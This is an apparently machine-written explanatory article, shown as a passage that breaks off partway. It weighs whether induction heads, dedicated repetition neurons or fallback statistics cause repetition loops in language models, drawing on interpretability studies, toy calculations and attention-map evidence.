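# Do induction heads cause repetition loops in language models?

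## Repetition loops, induction heads and the competing explanations

A repetition loop is a failure of text generation in which a language model keeps producing the same words. For example, a model describing a town might write "The museum is open every day" over and over until it reaches its length limit. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that loops come from induction heads, small components that copy earlier patterns in a text. Another is that they come from components specialized for repetition. A third is that no particular component is responsible, and a model repeats itself when it has nothing better to predict.

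Language models read and write tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes word fragments or punctuation marks. A loop is output that, from some point on, keeps repeating the same sequence of tokens. Its period is the number of tokens in one cycle, so the museum loop has a period of seven if each word and the full stop count as one token each. If x(t) is the token at position t, a loop of period p that begins at position n satisfies x(t+p) = x(t) for every t from n onward.

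The onset of a loop (the model starts repeating itself) and its persistence (the model fails to stop) may well have different causes. Ordinary prose often repeats a phrase once or twice and then moves on, so an explanation of loops has to account for why the model doesn't stop as well as why it starts.

### How a model picks the next token

At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The model processes the new token just as it processes the tokens of the prompt. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) links loops to maximum-a-posteriori decoding, the family of methods that aim for the most probable output, of which greedy decoding is the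 simplest. Since greedy decoding involves no chance, it leaves a loop only if some other token gets a higher logit than the one that continues the cycle.

Most of the models discussed here are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each position in the text, and every layer adds something to it. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then brings in a mixture of information from them in proportion to the weights. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token's position a large weight. The other working parts are neurons in MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks, which act on one position at a time, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of research on model internals.

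A neuron cannot detect on its own that a text is repeating, because the earlier copy is at other positions. An attention head must first move information from those positions, so any explanation based on neurons that detect repetition must also include attention heads.

### The induction circuit

Anthropic researchers first described induction heads in 2021, in small transformers with two layers of attention and no MLP blocks. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then looked for them in models of up to about 13 billion parameters. The induction circuit needs two heads in different layers, so one-layer models do not have it.

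In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and stores the identity of that preceding token. In the later layer, the induction head compares the current token with these stored identities, attends to the positions where they match, and raises the logits of the tokens at those positions. As Barez and colleagues describe it, if the tokens at positions i and j are the same, with i earlier than j, the head attends from j to i+1 and makes the token at i+1 more likely to come next.

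Take the text "the cat sat on the cat":

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | the | cat | sat | on | the | cat |
| Mark (preceding token) | none | the | cat | sat | on | the |

At position 6 the current token is "cat". Only position 3, just after the earlier "cat", carries the mark "cat", so the head attends there. Position 3 holds "sat", so the head raises the logit of "sat".

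If the model now continues by greedy decoding and nothing opposes the head, it writes "sat" at position 7. Position 4 carries the mark "sat" and holds "on", so the model writes "on" next, and then "the", copied from position 5. At position 9 the current token is "the", and the two positions with that mark both hold "cat". At position 10 the current token is "cat", which again has two matches, position 3 from the prompt and position 7 from the model's own output. The output now repeats every four tokens. Each further cycle adds another match from the model's own text, and because all the matches agree, the copying rule keeps producing the same loop.

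In a real model, other heads and the MLP neurons also add to the logits, and much of what they add opposes the induction head. After "the cat sat on the", they presumably favour "mat" or "sofa". Whether the model copies the earlier token depends on how large the induction head's contribution is compared with theirs.

The rule does not depend on which tokens are involved. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare the mark to a variable in a computer program, because the circuit stores whatever token came before and retrieves it later by the same procedure, whether or not the phrase is familiar. Induction therefore differs from a memorised table of which words tend to follow which.

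The circuit can take more than one form. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a variant in which the earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and passes on their position, and the induction head then shifts that position one step forward. The result is the same, but a researcher who looked only for previous-token heads would miss this variant.

### Two scores that can disagree

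Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of ordinary language doesn't help. They check two properties and score each separately.

The prefix-matching score measures where the head attends. The researchers generate 25 random tokens, repeat the sequence four times, and average the attention the head gives, from each token, to the tokens that followed it in earlier repeats. The copying score measures what the head does with the token it attends to. The researchers take 25 random tokens without repetition, compute the head's direct effect on the logits, keep only the increases, and calculate the share that goes to the attended token. They then rescale that share to run from −1 to 1. They average both scores over ten examples.

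A head can score high on prefix matching and low on copying. In a 40-layer model, Olsson and colleagues identified a head that copies text literally, with a prefix-matching score of 0.75 and a copying score of 0.89. Another head in the same model, which helps translate between English, French and German, has a higher prefix-matching score, 0.85, but a copying score of only 0.20. The researchers guess that later layers have to process this head's output further before it affects the prediction.

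*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues for using the prefix-matching score alone, based on a result from Bansal and colleagues (2023). They removed heads in order of copying score, lowest first, and total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first removals. If nearly every head copies a little, a high copying score does not identify a distinct group of heads.

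That seems a sensible way to find the heads, but it makes it harder to tell what causes loops. Heads that copy without much prefix matching fall below the cut-off and stay in the model when an experimenter removes the "induction heads". Heads above the cut-off also do other work, such as translation, so removing them damages that too. Barez and colleagues add that induction in modern models appears to involve wider circuits spread over several layers, and the heads may be only part of these circuits.

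### Removing and replacing components

Attention patterns and scores show what a component does while a model loops, but researchers have to intervene on the component to find out whether the loop depends on it.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average value, and the researcher measures what changes. Activation patching replaces the component's activity in one run with its activity from another. In the standard demonstration, as Millière and Buckner describe it, the researcher records a model's internal activity while it reads "The capital of France is". The model then reads "The capital of Germany is", but the researcher replaces one component's activity with the recording from the France run. If the answer shifts from Berlin towards Paris, that component carries information that the answer depends on.

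Both methods calculate a component's effect as M in the normal run minus M in the altered run, where M is some measure of the behaviour. For loops, M could be the probability of the token that would continue the cycle, or the share of outputs that end in a loop.

Olsson and colleagues distinguish full ablation, which lets all later computation change, from pattern-preserving ablation, which freezes every attention pattern as it was in the normal run and lets only the content change. They warn that when two heads do similar work, removing either may have little effect even if the pair matters a great deal. In models with MLP blocks, removing a head can also push later neurons out of their usual range and break something the head had no real part in. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every ablation with the removal of a random set of components of the same size. They also distinguish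 necessity (the behaviour weakens without the component) from sufficiency (the component reproduces the behaviour when everything else is neutralised), and note that small circuits rarely pass both tests in practice.

### The copying hypothesis

The copying hypothesis is that loops occur when induction heads copy the model's own earlier output, much as in the cat example. Olsson and colleagues point out that these heads tend to repeat whole sequences, and a loop looks like that tendency continuing unchecked. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a version of this hypothesis from Wang and colleagues (2025), who call the problem "induction head toxicity". In their account, induction heads come to dominate the logits and suppress the other attention heads' contributions.

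Training produces heads that copy in this way because real text repeats names, phrases and whole passages, so copying reduces a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. Olsson and colleagues show a head that correctly predicts repeats of "Dursley", "Potters" and "a small son" in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. They also find that models abruptly become better at using earlier tokens to predict later ones between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, at the same time as induction heads form.

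Under the copying hypothesis, induction heads overgeneralize. Copying earlier text lowers loss on average, but the heads also copy in places where the text should not repeat. Standard training does little to prevent this because the context always comes from the corpus, so the model is never trained on text produced by its own copying.

The word arguably fits the early stages of a loop better than the later ones, though. Human writers nearly always go on to something else after a sentence has appeared twice, so a confident prediction of a third copy is clearly an error. After ten copies, the context resembles a chorus, a log file or boilerplate, and in real text an eleventh copy may be the right prediction. By then the head is arguably generalizing correctly from a text that hardly anyone would have written.

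### Dedicated components

The dedicated-component hypothesis is that some neurons, features or heads are specific to repetition and at least partly independent of induction heads. *Repetition Neurons* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2024) describes the best-known candidates, which are neurons that become much more active once text has begun to repeat. In two of the three models compared, the layers containing these neurons did not line up strongly with those containing induction heads. The survey on resource consumption also cites Yao and colleagues (2025), who used sparse autoencoders to look for "repetition features", directions in a model's activity that encode repetition. Sparse autoencoders are secondary networks that describe a model's activity using few active units.

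This view is attractive because detecting a repeat and prolonging it are separate tasks, and a model need not do both in the same heads. But the neurons can't be fully independent of attention heads, because they need some head to supply information about the earlier copy. This need not be an induction head, since a head that attends to previous copies of the current token would be enough. If it is an induction head, though, the neurons are a later stage of the copying mechanism rather than a competing explanation. Much of the disagreement is about whether the neurons depend on induction heads in this way.

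### The fallback account

According to the fallback account, a model repeats when it has no better prediction, without a specific circuit for repetition. The survey describes a natural form of repetition that appears very early in training and works as a degenerate fallback. Attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as newlines, and the loop continues even though the prompt contains no repetition.

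Loops can, in principle, arise without induction heads. A model with no attention heads that predicts each token from the previous one alone will loop under greedy decoding unless it ends the text first. Each token has a single most probable successor and the vocabulary is finite, so the model must eventually return to a token it has already produced, and everything from there repeats exactly. According to the fixed-point census's summary, Fu and colleagues (2021) derive repetition from related two-word statistics, in which some words are likely after so many others that generation keeps returning to them.

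It remains unclear how closely real models resemble that toy model. A capable transformer uses far more than the current token. When it repeats a long sentence word for word, even after common words that many different words could follow, something in the network has to retrieve the earlier wording. The fallback account best fits short cycles and weak models, and is less complete as an explanation of long cycles.

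Explanations based on training data are compatible with any of these mechanisms. The census cites Li and colleagues (2023), who trained GPT-2 on text sorted by how repetitive it was and found a strong correlation between repetition in the training text and in the output. It also cites Aoyama and Wilcox (2026), who report that the frequency of repeated token pairs in the training text determines whether induction heads form. Together, these results suggest that repetitive data may lead to loops by producing induction heads, but they don't establish it, since such data might equally well produce dedicated neurons or sharpen the two-word statistics.

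### Starting a loop or only sustaining it

In the strong version of the copying hypothesis, induction heads both start and sustain repetition loops, while in the weak version they only sustain loops that something else starts.

The cat example shows how the strong and weak claims differ. After "the cat sat on the", the text could still continue with "mat", but the induction head is already raising the probability of "cat", because "cat" followed the earlier "the". If that increase makes the model choose "cat", the strong claim is true of this loop. If the other parts of the model had no real preference, and "cat" came out on top for some unrelated reason, the head contributed only afterwards, and the weak claim is right. The weak claim is therefore compatible with a fallback account of onset, in which a model could run out of good predictions and repeat itself once, after which its copying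 heads keep the repetition going.

Prompted repetition, where the prompt asks for repeats or demonstrates them, can show what sustains a loop but provides almost no evidence about what starts one, because it begins after the point where a natural loop would have started. Evidence about onset has to come from natural repetition, meaning loops that arise after ordinary text. Similarly, ablating heads once a loop is running tests persistence, while ablating them before generation begins affects both onset and persistence.

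The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone accounts for repetition. These predictions follow from the proposed mechanisms and would be less distinct if several mechanisms acted together. The entry on head ablation under the fallback account assumes that models repeat when they have nothing better to predict, so removing useful heads could increase repetition.

| Evidence | Copying, strong claim | Copying, weak claim | Dedicated components | Fallback |
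|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Copying tips the balance at onset; the repeated tokens then gain probability with each cycle | Copying does not decide the onset; the gain comes as cycles accumulate | The gain comes once the components become active | No strong candidate just before onset; the repeat wins by default |
| Attention | Prefix matching is strong from the onset | Prefix matching takes over after the onset | No single pattern, though some head must carry information about the earlier copy | Weights gather on low-information tokens such as newlines |
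| Head ablation | Fewer loops start, and running loops break | Repeats start as often but end sooner | Loops largely survive, unless the removed heads feed the components | Loops survive and may become more common |
| Neuron ablation | Little effect, unless the neurons relay the heads' output | Little effect, unless the neurons relay the heads' output | Loops weaken while the copying of random sequences survives | No set of neurons matters much more than a random set of the same size |
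| Models without induction heads | Few loops or none | Repeats start but soon end | Loops occur if the components have formed | Loops are common |

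## How the probability of repeating rises as a loop continues

Researchers can record what a model writes and the probability it gave each token without looking inside the model. These records cannot show which heads or neurons are involved, but they can rule out some explanations of how loops work, the simplest of which involves no copying.

### Why greedy decoding has to cycle

A model that uses only the current token must eventually loop under greedy decoding, and so must one with a longer memory. Suppose the model uses at most the last W tokens, its context window, and drops the oldest token whenever the window overflows. Each window determines the next, and the number of possible windows is finite, so unless the model ends the text, it must eventually return to an earlier window and repeat itself from there. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language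 Models* (2026) gives a similar proof and treats greedy looping as a direct consequence of it.

The argument is easiest to follow with a window of one token. A bigram table gives the probability of each next word from the current word alone. Here is an invented one with four words:

| Current word | the | rain | fell | and |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.05 | **0.80** | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| rain | 0.10 | 0.10 | **0.50** | 0.30 |
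| fell | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | **0.60** |
| and | **0.50** | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Starting from "the", greedy decoding picks "rain", then "fell", then "and", then "the" again. The output repeats these four words forever, even though the table does no copying.

However, the general argument is a very weak explanation of the loops people actually see. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, there are about 10^4,699 possible full windows, and the proof only guarantees a cycle by the time the model has run through them all. The cycle could also be too long for a reader to notice. Until the text fills the window, each step makes it longer, so no state can recur. The proof therefore does not apply to the first 1,000 tokens, whereas real loops often begin within the first hundred.

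Short, early loops must arise because many different contexts lead to the same few continuations. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an example in which a model repeatedly rewrites a sentence, seeing only the latest version each time. Under greedy decoding, the rewrites usually reached a fixed sentence or a short cycle after a few steps. The finite number of possible sentences can't explain why this happened so quickly, because that number is astronomically large. The model must have been rewriting different sentences into the same few.

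A model's looping behavior changes with how much of its own text it has as context. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* limited models to their last two tokens and counted how often greedy decoding ended in one token repeated forever. It cites a companion paper in which these endings disappeared in four of six models when the context was extended to 16 tokens. The count excludes cycles of more than one token, so those models may still have looped in other ways. Even so, loops in a model with a very short context are a poor guide to loops in the same model with its full context.

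In a bigram model, the probability of repeating the loop does not rise as the loop continues, and this matters more than the size of the bound. The table gives every full pass, from the first to the hundredth, a probability of 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.12. If the model chose words at random according to the table, it would complete three passes in a row less than 0.2% of the time.

### High-inflow words

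The most developed theory of this kind dates from before current models. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, which appeared in conference proceedings in 2021, asked which features of a word-to-word table make repetition likely. They let B be the table of transition probabilities without the end-of-text token, and m the average number of words that can follow a given word. Their measure, the average repetition probability, is

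R = Σ tr(B^(2k)) / m^k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The diagonal of B^k holds each word's probability of returning to itself after k steps, and the exponent is 2k because a repetition requires going round the same loop twice. Dividing by m^k averages over the paths the text could have taken.

Greedy decoding gives each word exactly one successor, so m is 1. In the rain example, every second term of the sum is then 4, so R grows without limit, which matches the endless loop.

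Fu and colleagues then derive upper bounds on R. One of these bounds is larger when some words have high "inflow", the sum of the probabilities of reaching a word from all other words. In the table above, "rain" has the highest inflow, at 0.80 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 1.30. They argue that inflow, rather than frequency, produces repetition, and so they trace the problem to language itself.

Some of their experiments support this. They merged high-inflow pairs such as "involved in" into single vocabulary items and retrained a transformer. With ordinary temperature sampling, the share of generated text in repeated snippets fell from about 41% to 29%. With greedy decoding and no merging, the share was 92%.

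But a growing upper bound allows more repetition without causing it. Later work also weighs against inflow as a cause. Li and colleagues, in *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023), found that merging only the high-inflow pairs that were also repetitive in the training text worked about as well as merging all high-inflow pairs, while merging the same number of random high-inflow pairs did not help. In the census, the tokens at which two-token loops ended had higher inflow than typical tokens of similar frequency in only one of 13 models, although they ranked in the top tenth for inflow in 12 of the 13 when frequency was not held constant.

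The larger difficulty is applying the table to a real language model. Fu and colleagues allow the table to change from step to step, but their guarantee holds only if the changes are small, independent and average to zero. If a model becomes steadily more likely to repeat a phrase as the phrase accumulates, the changes all go in one direction and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Self-reinforcement

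*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compared human writing with the output of several decoding methods and concluded that maximizing probability is the wrong goal for open-ended text. Its examples included loops in which each repetition made the next more likely. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cites these examples as evidence against the word-to-word model and sets out to measure the effect.

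Researchers trained a 16-layer transformer with 750 million parameters on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random words, wrote each one 100 times in a row, and recorded the probability the model gave to each token in each copy. For each copy, they calculated the average token probability, the share of tokens that had become more probable than in the first copy, and the share that had both risen in probability and become the model's top choice. The last measure matters most for greedy decoding, which always picks the top choice.

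In all three collections, a single earlier copy made more than 90% of tokens more probable. All three measures then rose as copies accumulated and eventually levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect.

The experimenters wrote the repeated copies themselves, so these curves show how loops persist but not how they start. Xu and colleagues also checked one loop that their model had entered unaided, in which it repeated a sentence about a crater on the Moon, "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands." The probability of "located" again rose with each repetition. In *Penalty Decoding* (2023), Zhu, Hao and Wang measured the effect during ordinary generation and found it strong under greedy decoding, though weaker for longer sequences of tokens. Random sampling reduced it. Natural and prompted repetition follow different curves, and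 the differences become informative when considered together with attention patterns.

The crater sentence is evidence against a word-to-word table because it contains both "the southern" and "the northern". A greedy bigram model would always follow "the" with the same word. A model that looked back two words could produce both phrases, so the sentence alone doesn't show that the model is copying.

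Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, repeated the experiment on much larger models: seven sizes of OPT, up to 30 billion parameters, and four of LLaMA, up to 65 billion. Every model became much more likely to produce a sentence after ten copies of it. In the smallest LLaMA model, the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1 as "Answer is A" repeated.

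*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) gives the most recent curves, from tests of eleven instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on up to 200 copies. It reports log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), which still show differences when p is very close to 1. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 0.5, and 6 means about 0.998. In all eleven models, the log-odds of a typical token climbed steeply over the first few copies. In most models, the log-odds then kept rising slowly, with dips of at most 0.6 in three models. After 200 copies, they ranged from 6 in Llama-3.2-3B to 18 in Gemma-2-9B.

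A similar effect occurs in speech models. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) studied models that listen and speak at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, into the model's recent output and counted how often the model said it over the next 20 seconds. The more times they had inserted the word, the more often the model said it.

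### Random words and unlikely sentences

In the 2022 experiment, repetition raised the probability even of sentences made of random words, which a model has no linguistic basis for predicting. Their probability rose more slowly than that of real sentences and levelled off lower. Xu and colleagues also sorted the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability and found that the groups that started higher also reached higher values. They suggest that this makes greedy decoding especially prone to loops, since it produces sentences to which the model already assigns high probability.

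In the larger models, however, Yan and colleagues report that the probability of random sentences rose from near zero to nearly one. They attribute the disagreement to the size of the models and of their training data. (They describe the 2022 model as having 150 million parameters, while the original paper gives 750 million, but it was small either way.) So a low starting probability slows the rise but doesn't prevent it in a capable enough model.

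When a model becomes nearly certain of the next word in a repeated string of nonsense, the information has to come from the earlier copies, because no memorised phrase or common word pair can explain that certainty. This counts against any explanation based purely on which words usually go together.

### How rising confidence traps a model

An average token probability near 1 can make a loop sound more secure than it is. To stay in the loop, a model has to get every token of the cycle right. Chen and Wang therefore multiply the probabilities together. If Q(j) is the probability of completing one more copy when j copies are already present, the probability of completing m more copies after k is

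Q(k) × Q(k+1) × … × Q(k+m−1).

The probability of repeating the whole cycle is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the least likely token can largely determine it. After 200 copies, the typical token in Llama-3.2-3B has a probability of about 0.998, but the median chance of leaving the loop during the next copy is still about one in ten. In Qwen3-8B, the median chance is about one in 6,000.

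A small chance of escaping the loop helps only if the decoding method can select a less probable token. Greedy decoding can't, because it always picks the most probable one. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling to remedy degenerate text, keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability, say 0.9. Once the repeated token alone reaches 0.9, it is the only one left, and Chen and Wang call that position locked. Depending on the model, between 71% and 100% of the sequences they tested with top-p at 0.9 were locked at every position through the last ten copies, compared with none under unrestricted sampling.

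A loop can continue to the length limit without being locked. When Chen and Wang had Qwen3-4B write 360 structured outputs, such as tables and lists, 59 looped to the limit with the developers' recommended settings, and 53 did so at the same temperature with no tokens discarded. The number fell to 24 at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged instead of shifting them towards the most likely tokens.

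Self-reinforcement therefore helps explain why loops last, but it is less clear whether it also determines how often they occur. The 2022 paper has some evidence on both sides. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on artificially repeated sentences, penalizing it unless each token's probability halved from one copy to the next. The reinforcement disappeared, and under greedy decoding the share of duplicate sentences fell from 14.5% to 2.9%. Repeated four-word sequences fell only from 44% to 22%, compared with 1.1% in human text.

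A rival method, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. According to Xu and colleagues, it left the self-reinforcement effect in place. One version still cut duplicate sentences to 0.05%. The continuations were only 100 words long, which gave loops little time to develop, but the result suggests that a model can have a strong self-reinforcement effect and still rarely loop if it rarely produces the first repeat.

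### A toy copying head

An attention head that copies would produce curves of roughly this shape without needing to count anything. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose the head is about to predict the next token in a loop. There are 50 positions in the context that don't match, each with a weight of 1. Each earlier occurrence of the pattern adds one matching position with a weight of 20. After n occurrences, the share of the head's attention that goes to the matches is

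a(n) = 20n / (20n + 50).

The head raises the repeated token's logit in proportion to this share, a(n), by at most 10. Without the head, the token's log-odds would be −4, so with it they are −4 + 10 × a(n).

| Earlier occurrences | Share of attention | Log-odds | Probability of repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4.00 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.29 | −1.14 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 2.15 | 0.90 |
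| 8 | 0.76 | 3.62 | 0.97 |

The induction head applies the same rule throughout the loop. The probability of repeating rises because a growing share of positions point to the same next token, and it levels off because that share can't exceed 1. Under greedy decoding with a single strong competitor, the model would keep repeating after the second occurrence, when the probability passes one half.

The toy model also reproduces the effect of a sentence's initial probability. With base log-odds of −8, as for a random word, the probability after eight occurrences is 0.41, and it can never exceed 0.88. If the head's maximum boost is 16 instead of 10, the same word's probability reaches 0.985 after eight occurrences. A stronger copying mechanism in larger models could therefore explain the disagreement over random sentences, although nobody has shown that it does.

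This simplified calculation overstates the head's effect because it ignores the non-matching positions that each new copy adds in a real loop. If a seven-token loop adds six of them per cycle, the share of attention on matching positions can't rise above 20/26, and the ceiling on the probability of repeating drops from 0.998 to about 0.976.

### Other mechanisms that use context

The rise shows that the mechanism uses a lot of context. In a loop of 20 tokens, for example, the last 160 tokens are the same after eight copies as after nine. If the model's probability of repeating differs between the two, it must be responding to earlier text or to the total length of the text. A fixed table of short phrases, however large, would give the same probability both times.

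Copying fits that requirement, but so would other mechanisms. Neurons that became more active with each repetition and then levelled off could add the same boost to the logits. The model might also be reasonably inferring what kind of text it is reading, because words that have already appeared are more likely to appear again. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, Yan and colleagues found that a word's chance of recurring grew with the number of times it had already occurred. Chen and Wang note that the copying behind their curves is usually attributed to induction heads, but they did not test this.

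Some of the effect doesn't look like strict induction. Yan and colleagues kept two tokens of a sentence fixed and replaced all the others with new random tokens in every copy. When the two fixed tokens were next to each other, the probability of the second rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several copies, as expected from an induction head. When random tokens separated them, it still rose to about 0.2, and the distance made little difference. The token just before the second fixed token was then different in every copy, so a head that matches only the current token would have had nothing to copy. The rise might have come from a head that attends a set distance back, since the fixed tokens were at the same place in each copy, or from a general boost for words already in the text.

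Yan and colleagues also prevented every token in LLaMA-65B from attending to the token immediately before it, which made the reinforcement between adjacent tokens about ten times weaker. An induction circuit that relies on previous-token heads should fail in this way, because those heads could no longer copy the information about the preceding token that the induction head matches against. But the restriction applied to every attention head, so it would also have disabled any other mechanism that depends on which token came before.

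## Where models attend while they loop

Blocking attention to the preceding token greatly weakened self-reinforcement in LLaMA-65B, but the restriction applied to every attention head. Researchers can test whether induction heads in particular contribute to a loop by looking at where individual heads attend. The copying hypothesis predicts that induction heads will attend specifically to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, because prefix matching selects those positions.

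### The pattern that prefix matching predicts

Suppose a loop has period k and each token occurs only once per cycle. At position t, the earlier copies of the current token are at t−k, t−2k, t−3k and so on. An induction head attends to the position right after each copy, so its attention should fall k−1, 2k−1, 3k−1 (and so on) positions back.

In the earlier example, the model repeated "cat sat on the", so k is 4. When it has just written "cat" at position 14, the earlier copies of "cat" are at positions 10, 6 and 2. An induction head attends to "sat" at positions 11, 7 and 3, which are 3, 7 and 11 positions back. At position 15, each target also moves forward by one, so the distances stay the same.

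Researchers usually draw attention as a grid, with a row for each current position and a column for each position it can attend to. A fixed distance appears on this map as a diagonal line. Induction should produce several parallel diagonals, k columns apart. Other kinds of attention produce other shapes:

| Where the head attends | Positions attended to from position 14 | Positions back | Shape on the map |
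|---|---|---|---|
| After earlier copies of the current token (induction) | 11, 7, 3 | 3, 7, 11 | Diagonals k apart |
| Earlier copies of the current token | 10, 6, 2 | 4, 8, 12 | Diagonals k apart, shifted by one |
| The preceding token | 13 | 1 | One diagonal |
| Recent tokens in general | 13, 12, 11 and so on, fading | 1, 2, 3 and so on | A band along the main diagonal |
| The first token | 1 | 13, growing by one each step | One vertical stripe |
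| A particular token, such as "the" | 13, 9, 5, 1 | 1, 5, 9, 13, all growing by one each step | Vertical stripes |

The patterns are easiest to tell apart when the period is long, because an induction head's nearest target moves farther back as the period grows. In a 25-token loop, that target is 24 positions back. A preference for recent text covers the same short distance whatever the period.

Very short loops are much less informative. If a model repeats a two-token sequence, the nearest predicted distance is 1, the same as for a previous-token head. If it repeats a single token, the predicted distances are 0, 1, 2 and so on, so every position in the loop matches the prediction.

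Tokens that occur twice in a cycle also complicate the prediction. The looping sentence about the Moon crater ends with "the southern edge of the northern highlands". At the second "the", a head that matches only the current token would attend to "southern", three words back, as well as to "northern" in the previous copies. "Southern" has by then occurred once more than "northern", so such a head would favour the wrong word. But the model wrote "northern" every time. Either other components corrected the head's error, or the head matched more context than one token.

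### Which earlier copy a head attends to

Some induction heads use more context. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row and compared the attention maps of five induction heads in one layer.

One head attended mainly to the latest copy, k−1 positions back. Another spread its attention about equally over all earlier copies. A third attended most to the very first copy, which in the seventh repetition is 6k−1 positions back. A fourth also attended to tokens around the predicted positions. Measuring attention only k−1 positions back would therefore have missed much of the induction in this layer.

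The differences also affect how well each head could explain self-reinforcement. A head that spreads its attention over all the copies works like the toy copying head and gains influence with each cycle, while one that attends only to the latest copy gains much less from a tenth repetition.

Saanum and Schulz then scrambled the words of the third copy, so it no longer helped predict the others. Two of the heads almost stopped attending to it. They also tested three scrambled versions of the phrase, each appearing three times in mixed order, so that every word had several possible successors, depending on the version. Most of the heads attended mainly to successors from the matching version, although one of them did so only after the first three repetitions. The heads' input from earlier layers must already contain the information that separates the versions. These heads could in principle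 handle the crater sentence.

Context can also determine whether induction heads attend to a repeated item. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) studied sentences that list the same item twice. In Llama-2-7B, the heads that matter most for copying sentences attended strongly to the repeated item in the test sentences but not in the controls. A head with a high prefix-matching score on random tokens may therefore not show the predicted diagonals in a particular loop.

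### Attention maps from actual loops

All of these researchers supplied the repeated text themselves. *LoopGuard* (2026), which proposes breaking loops by intervening in the model's stored record of earlier text, includes attention maps from loops that models generated on their own. Its prompts impose a strict structure, such as a schema to fill in, that tends to lead to repetition. In selected heads across several layers, attention concentrated on a small repeated stretch near the end of the output, which appears as narrow vertical stripes on the maps.

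Vertical stripes don't match the pattern expected from induction. They mean that successive positions keep attending to the same earlier positions, whereas prefix matching should move forward by one position at each step. The evidence is weak, though, because the maps show only selected heads and *LoopGuard* uses them as a qualitative illustration. A diagonal that runs for only a few dozen rows can also look almost vertical if a map squeezes thousands of columns into the width of a page.

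Another possibility is that attention heads favour recent tokens. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that looping reasoning models attend mostly to the latest, already repeated text. But recent text in a long loop consists of copies, so a head that matches the nearest copy and a head that favours recent tokens can look alike unless researchers measure exactly how far back each head attends.

The shapes can also occur together. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) examined how ESM-3, a model of protein sequences, completes repeated stretches of amino acids. Some of the heads involved attended at a fixed distance, some linked matching positions in the two copies, and some attended to particular amino acids wherever they occurred, which produced vertical stripes. ESM-3 fills in missing amino acids instead of predicting the next one, so its induction-like heads attend to the matching position rather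 than the one after it. Still, vertical stripes in some heads evidently don't rule out induction in others.

Even perfect diagonals would be weaker evidence for the copying hypothesis than they seem. Induction heads show prefix matching on repeated text, which is how researchers identify them, so they would probably produce the same diagonals if something else had caused the loop. Missing diagonals would be stronger evidence against the hypothesis than perfect ones would be for it.

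### The same loop after two kinds of prompt

Mahaut and Franzon (2025) took a more informative approach in *Repetitions are not all alike*. They held the looping text constant and varied how the model came to produce it, using three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. The paper has two versions with different evidence, and the first focuses on what each head contributes to the output.

For the main experiment, Mahaut and Franzon built their natural prompts from 16,000 sentences in the Pile, the public text collection on which Pythia was trained. They cut each sentence to its first 50 characters and had Pythia-1.4B continue it by greedy decoding for up to 300 tokens. They kept the prompts that led to a cycle of more than one token. If the loop began later in the output, they added the intervening text to the prompt so that the cycle would start at once.

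They then built a matching prompt for each loop by writing its repeated sequence twice, without the ordinary text that had led to it. One prompt repeats a sentence about ruthenium complexes being more efficient catalysts than iridium complexes. The model produced the same cycle from the original and matching prompts, so the researchers could compare natural and prompted repetition of the same text.

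The original Pile sentences led to natural loops 98.9% of the time in the 70M model, 82.5% in the 1.4B model and 83.1% in the 6.9B model. Every prompt with two copies led to a loop.

Mahaut and Franzon conclude that smaller models repeat more, but only the smallest model repeats noticeably more than the others. They used 1,000 sentences for the 70M and 6.9B models, too few to read much into the 0.6-point difference between the two larger models. Cycles averaged about 25 tokens, except in Pythia-70M, where they tended to be very short.

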